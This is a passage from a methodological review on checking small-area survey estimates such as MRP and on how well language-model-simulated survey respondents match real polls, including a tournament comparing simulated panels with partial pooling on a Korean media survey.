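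A researcher with a single ordinary survey can't measure either condition reliably, so she can't tell whether her estimates are good. A much larger sample helps. Going from 1,500 to 3,000 respondents made hardly any difference, but 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75. Simple state averages were usually even worse than MRP.

This kind of test can't detect errors that the small samples share with the large survey. If religious women refuse to take part in the large survey, they are missing from both the small samples and the benchmark. The benchmark also has its own sampling error. Buttice and Highton discuss an example in which a survey of 30,000 people includes 95 from Vermont, whose average would typically be off by about 5 points. Random subsamples also differ from many real polls, which interview people in a limited number of places to save money. Auslen (2024) reports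 in *Improving Subnational Opinion Estimation from Cluster-Sampled Polls* that MRP is generally less accurate with polls of that kind.

### Holding back part of a single survey

Most analysts have only one survey, so they fit the model to part of it and test it on the rest. In leave-one-out validation, the analyst holds back one respondent, fits the model to everyone else, scores the probability it gave to that person's actual answer, and repeats this for each respondent. Software can approximate the result without refitting the model each time, which makes this a convenient way to choose between MRP models.

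Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) show why this use of leave-one-out validation can mislead. They created 100 artificial populations of 10,000 people, drew a sample of 1,000 from each, and fitted 15 models using different combinations of four traits. One trait strongly affected both people's answers and their chance of being in the sample, so leaving it out would bias the population estimate. Another strongly affected only their answers.

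A model with only the first of these traits estimated the population average almost as well as the full model. A model with only the second did clearly worse, yet had a slightly better leave-one-out score. Across all models, the scores had a correlation of −0.98 with errors in predicting individuals in the sample, but only −0.53 with errors in the population estimate. (The correlations are negative because a high score should go with a low error.) Weighting the respondents to resemble the population strengthened the second correlation to −0.69. The scores correctly identified the best and worst models, but not the order of those in between.

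For simulated respondents, accuracy on individual choices, which matters for labelling training data, is weak evidence of accuracy on group opinion, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. The earlier simulator, for example, matched a group's distribution but agreed with its members only 52% of the time. When Kuh and colleagues looked at small groups instead of the whole population, the best model differed from group to group, and the leave-one-out scores did not identify it.

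Dong and Li's method scores the group estimates themselves. Household surveys often select a number of neighbourhoods and then interview households in each. Dong and Li divide the households in every selected neighbourhood into, say, five parts, so that each part is a smaller survey with the same design. The analyst then takes these steps:

1. Fit the model to four parts and compare its group estimates with direct estimates from the fifth.
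2. Repeat this until each part has served as the test, and average the squared gaps.
3. Correct the average for the sampling error in the test parts and for the dependence between the test and training parts.

One error remains if the survey happened to reach too many literate women, because all five parts will then tend to contain too many of them. The analyst can't measure this error, but Dong and Li derive an approximate upper limit for its effect on the comparison between two models. If the models' scores differ by less than the limit, the result is "inconclusive".

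The method for comparing models was tested on 50 artificial surveys of women's literacy, modelled on the ten provinces of Zambia. It correctly rejected a model that pulled the provinces much too strongly toward the overall average every time, and its comparison of two standard models was inconclusive every time. With the real 2024 survey, it produced the same two results for the country as a whole, but in two provinces, Lusaka and Copperbelt, one of the standard models was better by more than the limit. A researcher who cares most about those provinces could reasonably choose a different model than a researcher who wants the best average.

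A popular alternative is to hold out one whole area at a time. In the same 50 artificial surveys, this method ranked the over-smoothed model first every time. It tests how well a model predicts an area with no respondents. In normal use, the model has some respondents from each area and only needs to improve on their average. An uncorrected simulated panel, however, has no human respondents from any group. Holding out whole groups is the right test if a researcher wants to correct a panel with human answers from some groups and then use it for others.

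### Data thinning

Leave-one-out validation of individual respondents and Dong and Li's method both require individual answers, but statistical offices often release only a direct estimate and its sampling variance for each area. Data thinning, which Kawano and colleagues adapt for small area estimation, splits the estimate itself. If y is the direct estimate and D its variance, the analyst chooses a training fraction ε and draws a random number:

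training part ~ N(εy, ε(1 − ε)D)

test part = y − training part

The analyst then divides the training part by ε and the test part by 1 − ε to get two estimates of the same true share. For example, with ε = 0.6, the random draw for the 60% estimate from the 40 women over 70 will be around 0.36. If it is 0.39, the test part is the remaining 0.21, so the training estimate is 0.39 / 0.6 = 65% and the test estimate is 0.21 / 0.4 = 52.5%. These behave like the results of two independent surveys, one of 24 women and one of 16. The analyst fits the model to the training estimates for all groups, averages the squared gaps between its predictions and the test estimates, and subtracts the test estimates' sampling variance.

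The independence depends on the direct estimates being normally distributed with known variances. Both assumptions are doubtful when only a few people in a group have answered. A small ε leaves the model too little data and makes simpler models look better than they are, while an ε close to 1 makes the test estimates too noisy to be useful. Kawano and colleagues recommend a value between 0.5 and 0.7, with about five repetitions.

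They tested this by choosing how much local detail a model of employment should contain, using individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, for 281 areas of California. Over three sample sizes, data thinning came closer to the best choice than two standard criteria that penalise a model for its complexity. Thinning performed worst with the smallest samples, which averaged about 47 people per area, because splitting an already noisy estimate adds more noise. Both criteria did better than thinning on those samples.

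### Stated errors and interval coverage

A small-area estimate usually comes with an estimated mean squared error, which needs no outside data. For the women over 70 it was 0.0024, or a typical error of about 5 points. But Dong and Li note that most of the theory behind these error estimates assumes the groups' departures from their predictions follow a normal distribution, and averages over them. The estimated error therefore describes a typical group and can be far too small for an unusual one.

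Suppose again that the true share is 62%, which is 17 points above the prediction of 45%. With 40% of the weight on the direct estimate, the expected squared error for this group is

0.4² × 0.006 + 0.6² × 0.17² ≈ 0.011

That is a typical error of nearly 11 points, about twice the stated one.

One way to test stated errors is to measure interval coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Coverage should be about 95% for 95% intervals. In the example, the interval would extend a little under 10 points on each side of the estimate and would contain the true 62% in only about 42% of surveys. Coverage across all groups could still be close to 95% if most groups were nearer to their predictions.

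Buttice and Highton found both problems when they checked 90% intervals in their artificial populations. Average coverage under the four sets of conditions was 85%, 80%, 91% and 79%. The lowest coverage came from the conditions in which MRP estimated state opinion best, so intervals can be unreliable even when the estimates are good. Under those conditions, only 28% of states had coverage between 85% and 95%. Measuring coverage requires true values, so an analyst with one survey has to rely on tests from other questions or from artificial data.

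### When to withhold a figure

Statistical offices also need a rule for deciding whether a figure is good enough to publish. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which published the early synthetic estimates of disability, set out its rule for percentages in its 2017 *Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*. The center withholds a percentage if the sample is smaller than 30, before or after adjusting for the survey's design, or if the 95% interval is at least 30 points wide. Otherwise, a percentage passes if its interval is no more than 5 points wide. If the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, the center withholds the percentage when the interval is wider than 130% of it. For example, an estimate of 5% with an interval 8 points wide would fail.

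The direct estimate for the women over 70 would fail too. The sample includes 40 of them, but the center's cautious formula gives an interval from about 43% to 75%, which is 32 points wide. If the center counted simulated answers as respondents, the simulated panel of 400 women would pass easily, because the interval around its 78% would be only 8 points wide. The rule uses sample size and interval width as signs of reliability, but neither indicates reliability when the answers come from a model with an unknown bias.

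### What a simulated panel would need

Each requirement below comes from one of these checks. A panel could satisfy most of them in principle, but only with human data.

| Requirement | Could a simulated panel meet it? | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with a census or election result | Yes, if the result is not in the training text | A trustworthy count for each group, on the same or a closely related question |
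| Work across many questions | Yes | Large surveys on many topics, with enough people in each group to serve as a benchmark |
| Predict answers held back from fitting | Yes | Respondents in each group whose answers nobody used to choose prompts or correct the panel |
| Predict groups it has no data on | Yes | Real answers from whole groups held out of any correction |
| State its likely error | Not from simulated answers alone | Direct estimates for many groups, with their sampling variances |
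| Have intervals with the right coverage | Yes, once it has a measured error | Accurate answers for many groups or questions not used to set the intervals |
| Add up to known totals | Yes, by reweighting or shifting the answers | A reliable total, plus answers from within the groups to check that they are right too |
| Pass a publication threshold | Not by counting simulated answers | Under the health statistics rule, at least 30 real respondents in the group and a narrow enough interval |

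## Comparisons of simulated answers with real surveys

Researchers have compared simulated panels with real surveys since 2022, mostly in the United States. In the best cases, a simulated panel comes about as close to the survey result as a second poll would, and in the worst, it puts the wrong side ahead. Accuracy depends on whether the comparison covers national totals, groups or individuals, and on whether the model could have learned the answers from published polls.

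### The first results

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), and the predicted votes matched the participants' real votes 90% of the time, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026), a report by the American survey company Verasight. However, ANES personas like these typically include party identification and ideology, which predict most Americans' votes even without a language model.

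*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with the public on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the response scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Verasight summarises the result as showing that simulation works much better for majority groups, especially white people, than for others.

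Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, used ChatGPT to simulate ANES participants, including their "feeling thermometer" scores, which record how warmly people feel toward various groups. The average scores looked very similar to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little. Regressions of the scores on demographic traits also often gave different results than they did with human data, so a researcher relying on the simulation could have got the averages right and still been wrong about who holds which opinion. The same prompt also produced different answers over three months. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) point out that later papers have generally cited this study as an example of success because of its averages.

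### Four levels of agreement

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. The narrowest test is whether the simulated version of a person gives the same answer that person gave. Researchers can also compare the distribution of answers to each question, or the correlations between questions, such as whether people who distrust the government tend to distrust vaccines. Finally, they can compare the complete sets of answers that individual respondents give.

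A simulation can match a real survey's distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions, even if no simulated respondent answers every question the way any real person did. Suppose people answer three yes-or-no questions, and everyone says yes to either none of them or exactly two, with the four possible patterns equally common. Each question then splits 50–50, and no two questions are correlated. Now suppose every simulated respondent says yes to either one question or all three, with those four patterns also equally common. The splits and correlations are the same, but no simulated respondent shares a full set of answers with any real one. A developer who used this panel to adapt an assistant to different kinds of user would be relying on combinations of answers that no real respondent gave.

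### National totals on familiar questions

Verasight has published the most detailed series of recent tests. It sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it gains if clients distrust simulated ones. But it publishes its prompts and has made a serious effort to improve the method from one report to the next.

Morris (2025) began the series with *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, which built personas from the demographic and political traits of 1,500 American adults surveyed in June 2025. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points across several OpenAI models. With the most accurate model, GPT-4o-mini, 39% of simulated respondents approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 42% of real respondents.

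Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the strongest system they could. ("Digital twin" is a commercial name for a simulated respondent, often modelled on a particular person.) They took 1,000 profiles from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each profile's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits. They asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 1.8 points for voting intention in the next congressional election and 2.1 points for Trump's approval. Repeated polls of 1,000 real people would differ by similar amounts.

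That is a good result, and the model had no access to the survey answers it was compared with. But party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in answers to these two questions, so an ordinary regression could use the same relationship. Pollsters also ask both questions constantly, so there is little need to simulate the answers.

The 2026 Senate elections provided a stricter test, because the results did not exist when Verasight made its forecasts. It drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states, from population data adjusted to match the 2024 election, and used GPT-6-sol to estimate how they would vote. It fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date:

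| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners correctly predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were slightly more accurate. After removing the average lean, the root-mean-square error was about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Fourteen races are too few to measure this difference precisely. However, the simulation started from each state's real vote two years earlier.

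Some of the most favourable results concern rankings and differences instead of percentages. The PyMC Labs system for ranking product ideas is one example. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, cite research in which simulations of nationally representative samples predicted the outcomes of survey experiments about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of thousands of lay people. Such tasks are easier because a constant bias cancels out. If a simulation overstates support for a policy by 10 points whichever of two messages people read, the difference in support between the messages is still correct. This is encouraging for pilot studies, which often need only to find the more promising of two options.

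### New and less familiar questions

The system that Morris and colleagues built with GPT-5.4 did much worse on most other questions. Its average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points. It missed by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, D.C., by 10.1 on willingness to vote for a new party's candidate, and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained.

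Morris's 2025 test also included a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. The proposal was probably too recent to be in GPT-4o-mini's training data.

| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulation put the wrong side ahead, and the lack of "don't know" answers is not enough to explain the error. Among real respondents who had an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, still 20 points below the simulated figure. Morris notes that the models also hardly ever chose "don't know" on Trump's approval. This could be a serious defect for an AI developer, because many people may have no settled view on how an assistant should behave, and a simulated panel would assign them one.

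Simulated answers were no more accurate on non-political topics. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers in December 2025 to submit questions, and then asked 2,000 American adults to answer them. Morris and colleagues report an average error of 14.5 points for GPT-5.2 over 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other topics. They excluded questions that allowed several answers from this average because the simulation did so badly on them.

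Party loyalty predicts answers to the new questions less well than answers to the familiar ones, so missing training data may not be the only reason language models do worse on the new questions. Deportation has been a prominent issue for years, yet the error on it was still 9.2 points. Weak links between a persona's traits and its opinions may therefore reduce accuracy as much as missing training data does. Both problems are likely to affect simulated preferences between AI outputs, because few polls cover such preferences and party membership is probably a poor predictor of who wants a shorter answer.

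### Why a topline cannot validate a group

If simulated answers are off by 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of the population, the national figure moves by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. A survey of 1,000 people has a typical sampling error of about 1.6 points, so a researcher who compared only the national figures would not notice the problem. The same survey would include about 50 members of the group, and their average would have a typical error of about 7 points. A 20-point gap would stand out against that, so the researcher would find the problem in the same data if she looked at the group separately.

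In Morris's 2025 test, GPT-4o-mini overestimated disapproval of Trump by 5 points for the whole population but by 15 points for Black respondents (85% instead of 70%). The average error across racial and age groups was 8 points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says errors could reach 30 points in the smallest groups. Some of the largest gaps may be partly due to sampling error in the survey, since a direct estimate from 25 real people has a typical error of 10 points.

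Sampling error can't explain the errors by party, because the parties are large groups. In the test with GPT-5.4, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Simulated Democrats were not left-wing enough and simulated Republicans were not right-wing enough, so their errors partly cancelled out in the national total. The profiles may have caused some of these errors. Morris and colleagues predicted each profile's party, ideology and past vote with separate models, so some of their Republicans had probably voted for the Democratic candidate and held liberal views.

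Other researchers have also found larger errors for Republicans. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew, like Verasight, runs its own panel of human respondents. Huang and Lee, university researchers, tested how accurately three models simulated people's agreement that vaccines are safe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average error on a five-point scale was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. Errors were also larger for Republicans with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, but the gap was smaller.

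### Exaggerated groups and missing individuals

Researchers disagree about whether simulations make groups look too different or too similar. Pew's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. But in the Senate test, Verasight found that simulated differences between groups were too small, though they mostly went in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79 between the simulated and real figures.

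The way researchers ask for an answer may explain why some simulations exaggerate differences between groups and others shrink them. Suppose that 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If the model always returns the most likely answer for a persona, everyone in the first simulated group supports the policy and nobody in the second does, so a 30-point difference becomes 100 points. If the model returns probabilities instead, it can reproduce the real difference, but it can also shrink it, for example by giving 60% and 45%. Morris (2025) asked for the most likely answer, and the simulated Black respondents were too uniformly left-wing. Verasight asked for probabilities in both of its 2026 tests, and both made some political differences too small. Those tests also used a different model and different profiles, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

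*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès), the largest European comparison, matched 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, with simulated counterparts and compared each pair's answers to 15 questions about attitudes. Among the real participants, the traits included in the personas accounted for 19% of the variation in answers, and the other 81% was variation among people with similar profiles.

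The simulations reversed this balance. The persona accounted for variation equal to 62% of the total variation among real people with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. The remaining variation, calculated from the paper's figures, was only about 27% and 17% of the human total. The simulations therefore greatly exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and showed much too little variation among people of the same kind. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Asking the model again does not restore the missing individuality, since variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that real people show around the typical answer for their profile.

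In the same data, a single simulated answer was a better guide than a single real answer to what people with a given profile typically think. The correlation with the estimated typical answer for a profile was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for a real person with that profile (the square root of the 19% of variance that the persona explains). This advantage soon disappears as the number of respondents grows, because averaging removes individual differences among real people but not the model's bias.

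The simulated answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the person whose profile the model received. A perfect predictor given only the persona could reach about 0.44, so the models achieved roughly 60% of the highest possible correlation. Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents can help to compare broad segments of a population but cannot replace individuals. If a simulated annotator labelling training comparisons always gives the typical choice for its demographic group, a model trained on those labels will learn little about how people within the group differ.

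### Whether every real respondent has a simulated counterpart

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure for whole respondents, the respondent coverage gap. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point, and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. The calculation has three steps:

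1. For each real respondent, find the distance to the nearest simulated respondent, and take the 95th percentile of these distances. This describes people whom the simulation covers badly, without depending on a single extreme case.
2. Do the same for the distance from each real respondent to the nearest other real respondent.
3. Divide the first figure by the second.

respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real → simulated) / d₉₅(real → real)

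If the two distances are 0.36 and 0.30, the gap is 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. A gap of 1 means the simulated panel covers real people as well as another sample of real people would.

Kumagae and Kaneko used the American part of the World Values Survey, with 2,594 respondents, and the 2024 ANES, with 5,453. They divided each survey into overlapping cells defined by up to eight traits and simulated 100 respondents for each cell. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and four open-weight models. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers so that later answers could be consistent with them.

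The models were compared with three simple statistical baselines. The simplest draws each answer from the cell's real distribution for that question, independently of the other answers. The two-class model assumes that the cell contains two types of people, each with its own distribution for every question. The Gaussian copula reproduces each question's distribution and the correlation between each pair of questions.

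| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Two-class model | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |
| Six language models, adjusted to the real distributions | 1.126 to 1.150 | 1.178 to 1.232 |

All six models did worse than independent draws. But the baselines had a large advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same human respondents they used for scoring. Nobody could build such a baseline for a group without respondents. The last row is a fairer comparison with independent draws, since the adjustment gives the language models the real distribution for each question too. All six then did better than independent draws, so their answers reflect some of the real relationships between opinions,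 though less than the copula fitted to real answers does.

The models failed in two ways. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash-Lite produced simulated people who clustered around typical respondents and did not cover the rest. On the ANES, the other three models produced people whose combinations of answers were unusually far from those of any real respondent. Adding more simulated people narrowed the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real respondents in the World Values Survey, the three models Kumagae and Kaneko tested at this size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while the gap for independent draws had fallen to 1.00.

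An existing test of correlations between questions did not detect the problem. Independent draws scored 0.994 on it, and even real data could be expected to score at most 0.995. The test compares correlations across cells, so shuffling the answers to each question among the people in a cell leaves the score unchanged. A simulation can therefore pass if its older and younger people differ in the right ways on average, even if no simulated individual holds a realistic combination of views.

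### Richer personas and different prompts

Adding information about a person does not always make a simulation more accurate, though it usually would in a regression. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs to the prompt, switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and told the model to reason step by step. The fullest version came within one point of the real figure for congressional voting intention, but it was 11.3 points off on immigration and was the least accurate of the four versions on Trump's approval. The added opinions made the simulated answers agree better with individuals' real answers, but they did not correct the population totals and sometimes made them worse.

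Adding examples can also reduce accuracy. When Morris put 50 real people's traits and answers into the prompt, the average topline error rose from 4 to 6 points, and the correlation between simulated and real results for groups fell from 0.93 to 0.81. In the later test with GPT-5.4, a summary of current news made the simulated respondents converge on the national picture it described, while step-by-step reasoning about the persona reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that using demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model directly for the overall result.

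Huang and Lee simulated 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, from six traits. They varied only the prompt, moving party identification to different places in the profile and writing the prompt either casually or as a formal survey record. They scored individual answers with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large misses more than small ones.

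A formal prompt that put party first raised kappa for confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the gain for Gemini was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But when Huang and Lee averaged over the three positions for party, the formal style raised kappa for Claude while making its overall distribution of answers less accurate. This can happen because kappa also rises when predictions are more spread out. Average squared error rose in 8 of the 23 comparisons in which kappa rose.

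The choice of model made an even larger difference. In the real survey, 70% of people agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. Everyone agreed in GPT-5.4-mini's simulation, while 34% disagreed in Claude's. None of the three models put more than 5% of people in the neutral category. Two researchers who used different models could have reached opposite conclusions about public trust in vaccines. Their results could still have looked very stable, because Claude and Gemini each gave almost the same answers every time. An ordinary regression on the same six traits had clearly higher kappa than the language models in four of the six combinations of model and question. Huang and Lee tested the regression on people left out of the fitting.

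Personas can contain far more than demographic traits. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, based theirs on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans. Morris and colleagues note that the interviews improved predictions of people's answers to the General Social Survey but gave no significant advantage over shorter personas on personality questions or economic games. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park and colleagues caution that accurate individual predictions can still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the sample. The interviews also make simulation much less convenient, because the researcher has to find and talk to every person first.

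More detail may do little because the models rely on a few cues. In the European data, people's stated personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third for real people. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential trait, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Some added details do improve simulated group averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites C. Wang (2026), who found that naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, while predictions of individual answers remained nearly useless. A developer should therefore choose a prompt by testing it at the level she needs, either individual labels or group percentages.

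### Larger and newer models

The tests that name their models cover several generations:

| Test | Models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, August 2025 | GPT-4o-mini and other OpenAI models | 1,500 US adults |
| Morris and colleagues, September 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 1,500 US adults |
| Morris and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | About 15,000 interviews |
| Kumagae and Kaneko, October 2026 | Six smaller models, plus GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8,047 US respondents in two surveys |
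| Huang and Lee, November 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 340 US adults |
| *Answering the persona, not the person*, November 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini | 14,000 people in 28 European countries |
| Verasight, November 2026 | GPT-6-sol | 14 Senate elections |

Larger models have brought little improvement in these tests. In Morris's 2025 test, the more advanced o3 and GPT-5 were less accurate than GPT-4o-mini. A year later, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version performed about equally well. Combining GPT with Claude left the average error almost unchanged, which suggests that they share many biases. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

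Kumagae and Kaneko found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller coverage gaps than their cheaper counterparts in three of four comparisons. On the ANES, the two more expensive models did slightly better than independent draws, by no more than 0.016, but worse than the copula and the two-class model. Showing the models all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers, instead of at most three, reduced the gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey, but none did as well as the copula.

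Verasight's errors on highly polarised questions fell by about 60% between its first test and the one with GPT-5.4. However, the researchers also changed the profiles, the prompt and the way they collected answers, so the newer model may account for little of the improvement. GPT-6-sol is the only model of its generation in the table, and Verasight did not report results for an older model on the same Senate races. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since most of these tests. Earlier upgrades are a reason not to expect these models to do much better, but only a new comparison with real people can show whether they do.

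These tests also used only prompting. Training a model on survey answers, or correcting its output with a small human sample, might improve the simulated answers more than using a larger model would. Both methods require new human data for new questions.

### What resemblance to past surveys cannot show

Morris describes work by Yu and colleagues (2024), who simulated the 2020 presidential election and got state results that correlated above 0.9 with the actual ones. The model's training text may have contained those results, so the test can't distinguish predicting opinion from recalling the outcome. Testing on questions written after the model's training avoids this problem, but most of the largest errors come from such tests.

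Accuracy on one subject also does not transfer reliably to another. In the September 2025 test, the version that did best on congressional voting intention was the least accurate on Trump's approval.

The surveys in these comparisons cover votes, policies, values and trust, but not choices between two replies from an AI system. Those choices can depend on tone, length, a single tactless phrase or what the reader needs that day, and people may not know which reply they prefer until they see both. Morris and colleagues describe simulated answers as predictions, not measurements, and Pew similarly holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. Even if a simulated panel matched every past survey of women over 70, its answer about which reply a grieving woman of 74 would want would be an untested prediction.

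## Direct contests between simulated panels and MRP

A researcher who wants a figure for women over 70 usually has a small sample of real people and can apply MRP to it. A simulated panel is worth using if it gives a better estimate than MRP, or if adding it improves the MRP estimate. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) ran what appears to be the first direct comparison of the two, using a Korean survey of media use.

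### The Korean tournament

The Korea Media Panel Survey interviews all eligible members of about 4,000 households every year. Kim divided the 8,675 people aged 10 and over in the 2024 survey into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands. The task was to estimate what share of each cell uses a service, such as YouTube, a messaging app or paid content. The full survey's weighted figure counted as the true value. The study used eight of these yes-or-no questions, and its main results cover the six that the survey had also asked in 2023.

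Kim used an existing simulated panel, in which two language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE, had each answered the questions as about 8,000 personas from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a public set of invented people released by NVIDIA. Kim used only the percentages for each cell and did not average the two models' results.

Each round of the tournament began with a calibration sample of 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 real respondents. Kim then used ten methods to estimate the figures for the 14 cells. Six used no outside source of answers: direct estimates, raking, a regression on age and sex, MRP, beta-binomial shrinkage (a simpler form of partial pooling), and the overall average, which served as a minimum standard. Two used the previous year's survey, and two used the simulated panel. Kim drew 200 samples of each size and applied every method to the same ones, so that no method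 benefited from more favorable samples.

Kim tested the methods under three conditions. In the first, any cell could appear in the calibration sample. In the second, Kim removed all respondents from one cell, scored only the estimate for that cell, and repeated this for each of the 14 cells. In the third, the methods estimated the 2025 figures from 2024 respondents.

For each pair of methods, Kim calculated the difference in error in each of the 200 rounds and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the differences. A method won only if its error was lower across that whole range, and the win counted as practically meaningful only if the average difference was at least one percentage point. Kim registered this rule, the methods and seven predictions in August 2026, after a pilot with samples of 100 in the first condition but before running the tournament.

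The tournament's targets were the cells themselves, so it tested MRP's partial pooling but not its poststratification, the step that weights the cell estimates and adds them up.

### Groups with at least some respondents

The table gives the average error in percentage points when any cell could appear in the sample. The simulated panel rows use EXAONE, which usually did slightly better than Gemini here.

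| Method | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Simulated panel, corrected for bias | 8.7 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Simulated panel as a prior | 10.3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Direct estimates | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Overall average for every cell | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |

With 100 respondents, MRP was as accurate as direct estimates would be with about 384. Kim got this number by fitting a curve to the direct estimates' errors, but it is close to what the table shows, where MRP with 100 respondents and direct estimates with 400 both had an error of 6.5 points. Kim had already piloted the 100-respondent condition, so that result isn't fresh evidence. The results at the other sample sizes are, and in those MRP was as accurate as direct estimates with 3.4 to 4.1 times as many respondents. Kim had predicted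 that direct estimates would catch up with MRP between 200 and 400 respondents, but they still hadn't at 800.

With 50 respondents, the corrected panel was about as good as MRP, but it hardly improved as more respondents were added. With 400, simply averaging each cell's own respondents would have worked better than using the panel.

The previous year's survey beat every other method at small sample sizes. Copying its figures unchanged gave an error of 3.7 points, but those figures came from 9,699 real people. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, argue that researchers should compare methods under equal survey budgets, and Kim's follow-up analysis illustrates why. With only 800 people from the previous year, the error was 5.6 points, against 3.0 for MRP with 800 people from the current one. An old survey, when one exists, is still a serious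 alternative to a simulated panel because somebody has already paid for it, but there is usually no old survey of people's preferences between AI answers.

### Groups with no respondents: the panel as a prior

Simulation is most attractive for groups that no survey has reached. Kim tested two ways of using the panel for these groups and later added a third.

One way is to treat the panel's figure as a prior, as if it came from a number of earlier respondents. Call the panel's figure p₀ and the number of imaginary respondents κ. If y of the n real respondents in the cell say yes, the estimate is

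(y + p₀κ) / (n + κ)

Suppose the panel's figure for women over 70 is 78% and κ is 20. If 24 of 40 real women prefer the religious reply, the estimate is (24 + 15.6) / 60 = 66%, which lies between the real 60% and the simulated 78%. If the survey reached no women over 70, y and n are both zero:

(0 + p₀κ) / (0 + κ) = p₀

The κ cancels out, so the estimate is 78%, the same as the panel's. Surveying more people in other groups changes κ, and therefore the width of the interval, but not the estimate.

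In the tournament, with EXAONE's panel as the prior, the error for the missing cell was 14.4 points at every sample size from 50 to 800. With 800 respondents, giving the missing cell the average of everyone else had an error of only 12.1 points. The error was also constant with the previous year's survey as the prior, but it was only 3.7 points because that survey's figures were close to the truth. The formula keeps the error constant, and would do so for any source of information that a researcher attaches to each group separately.

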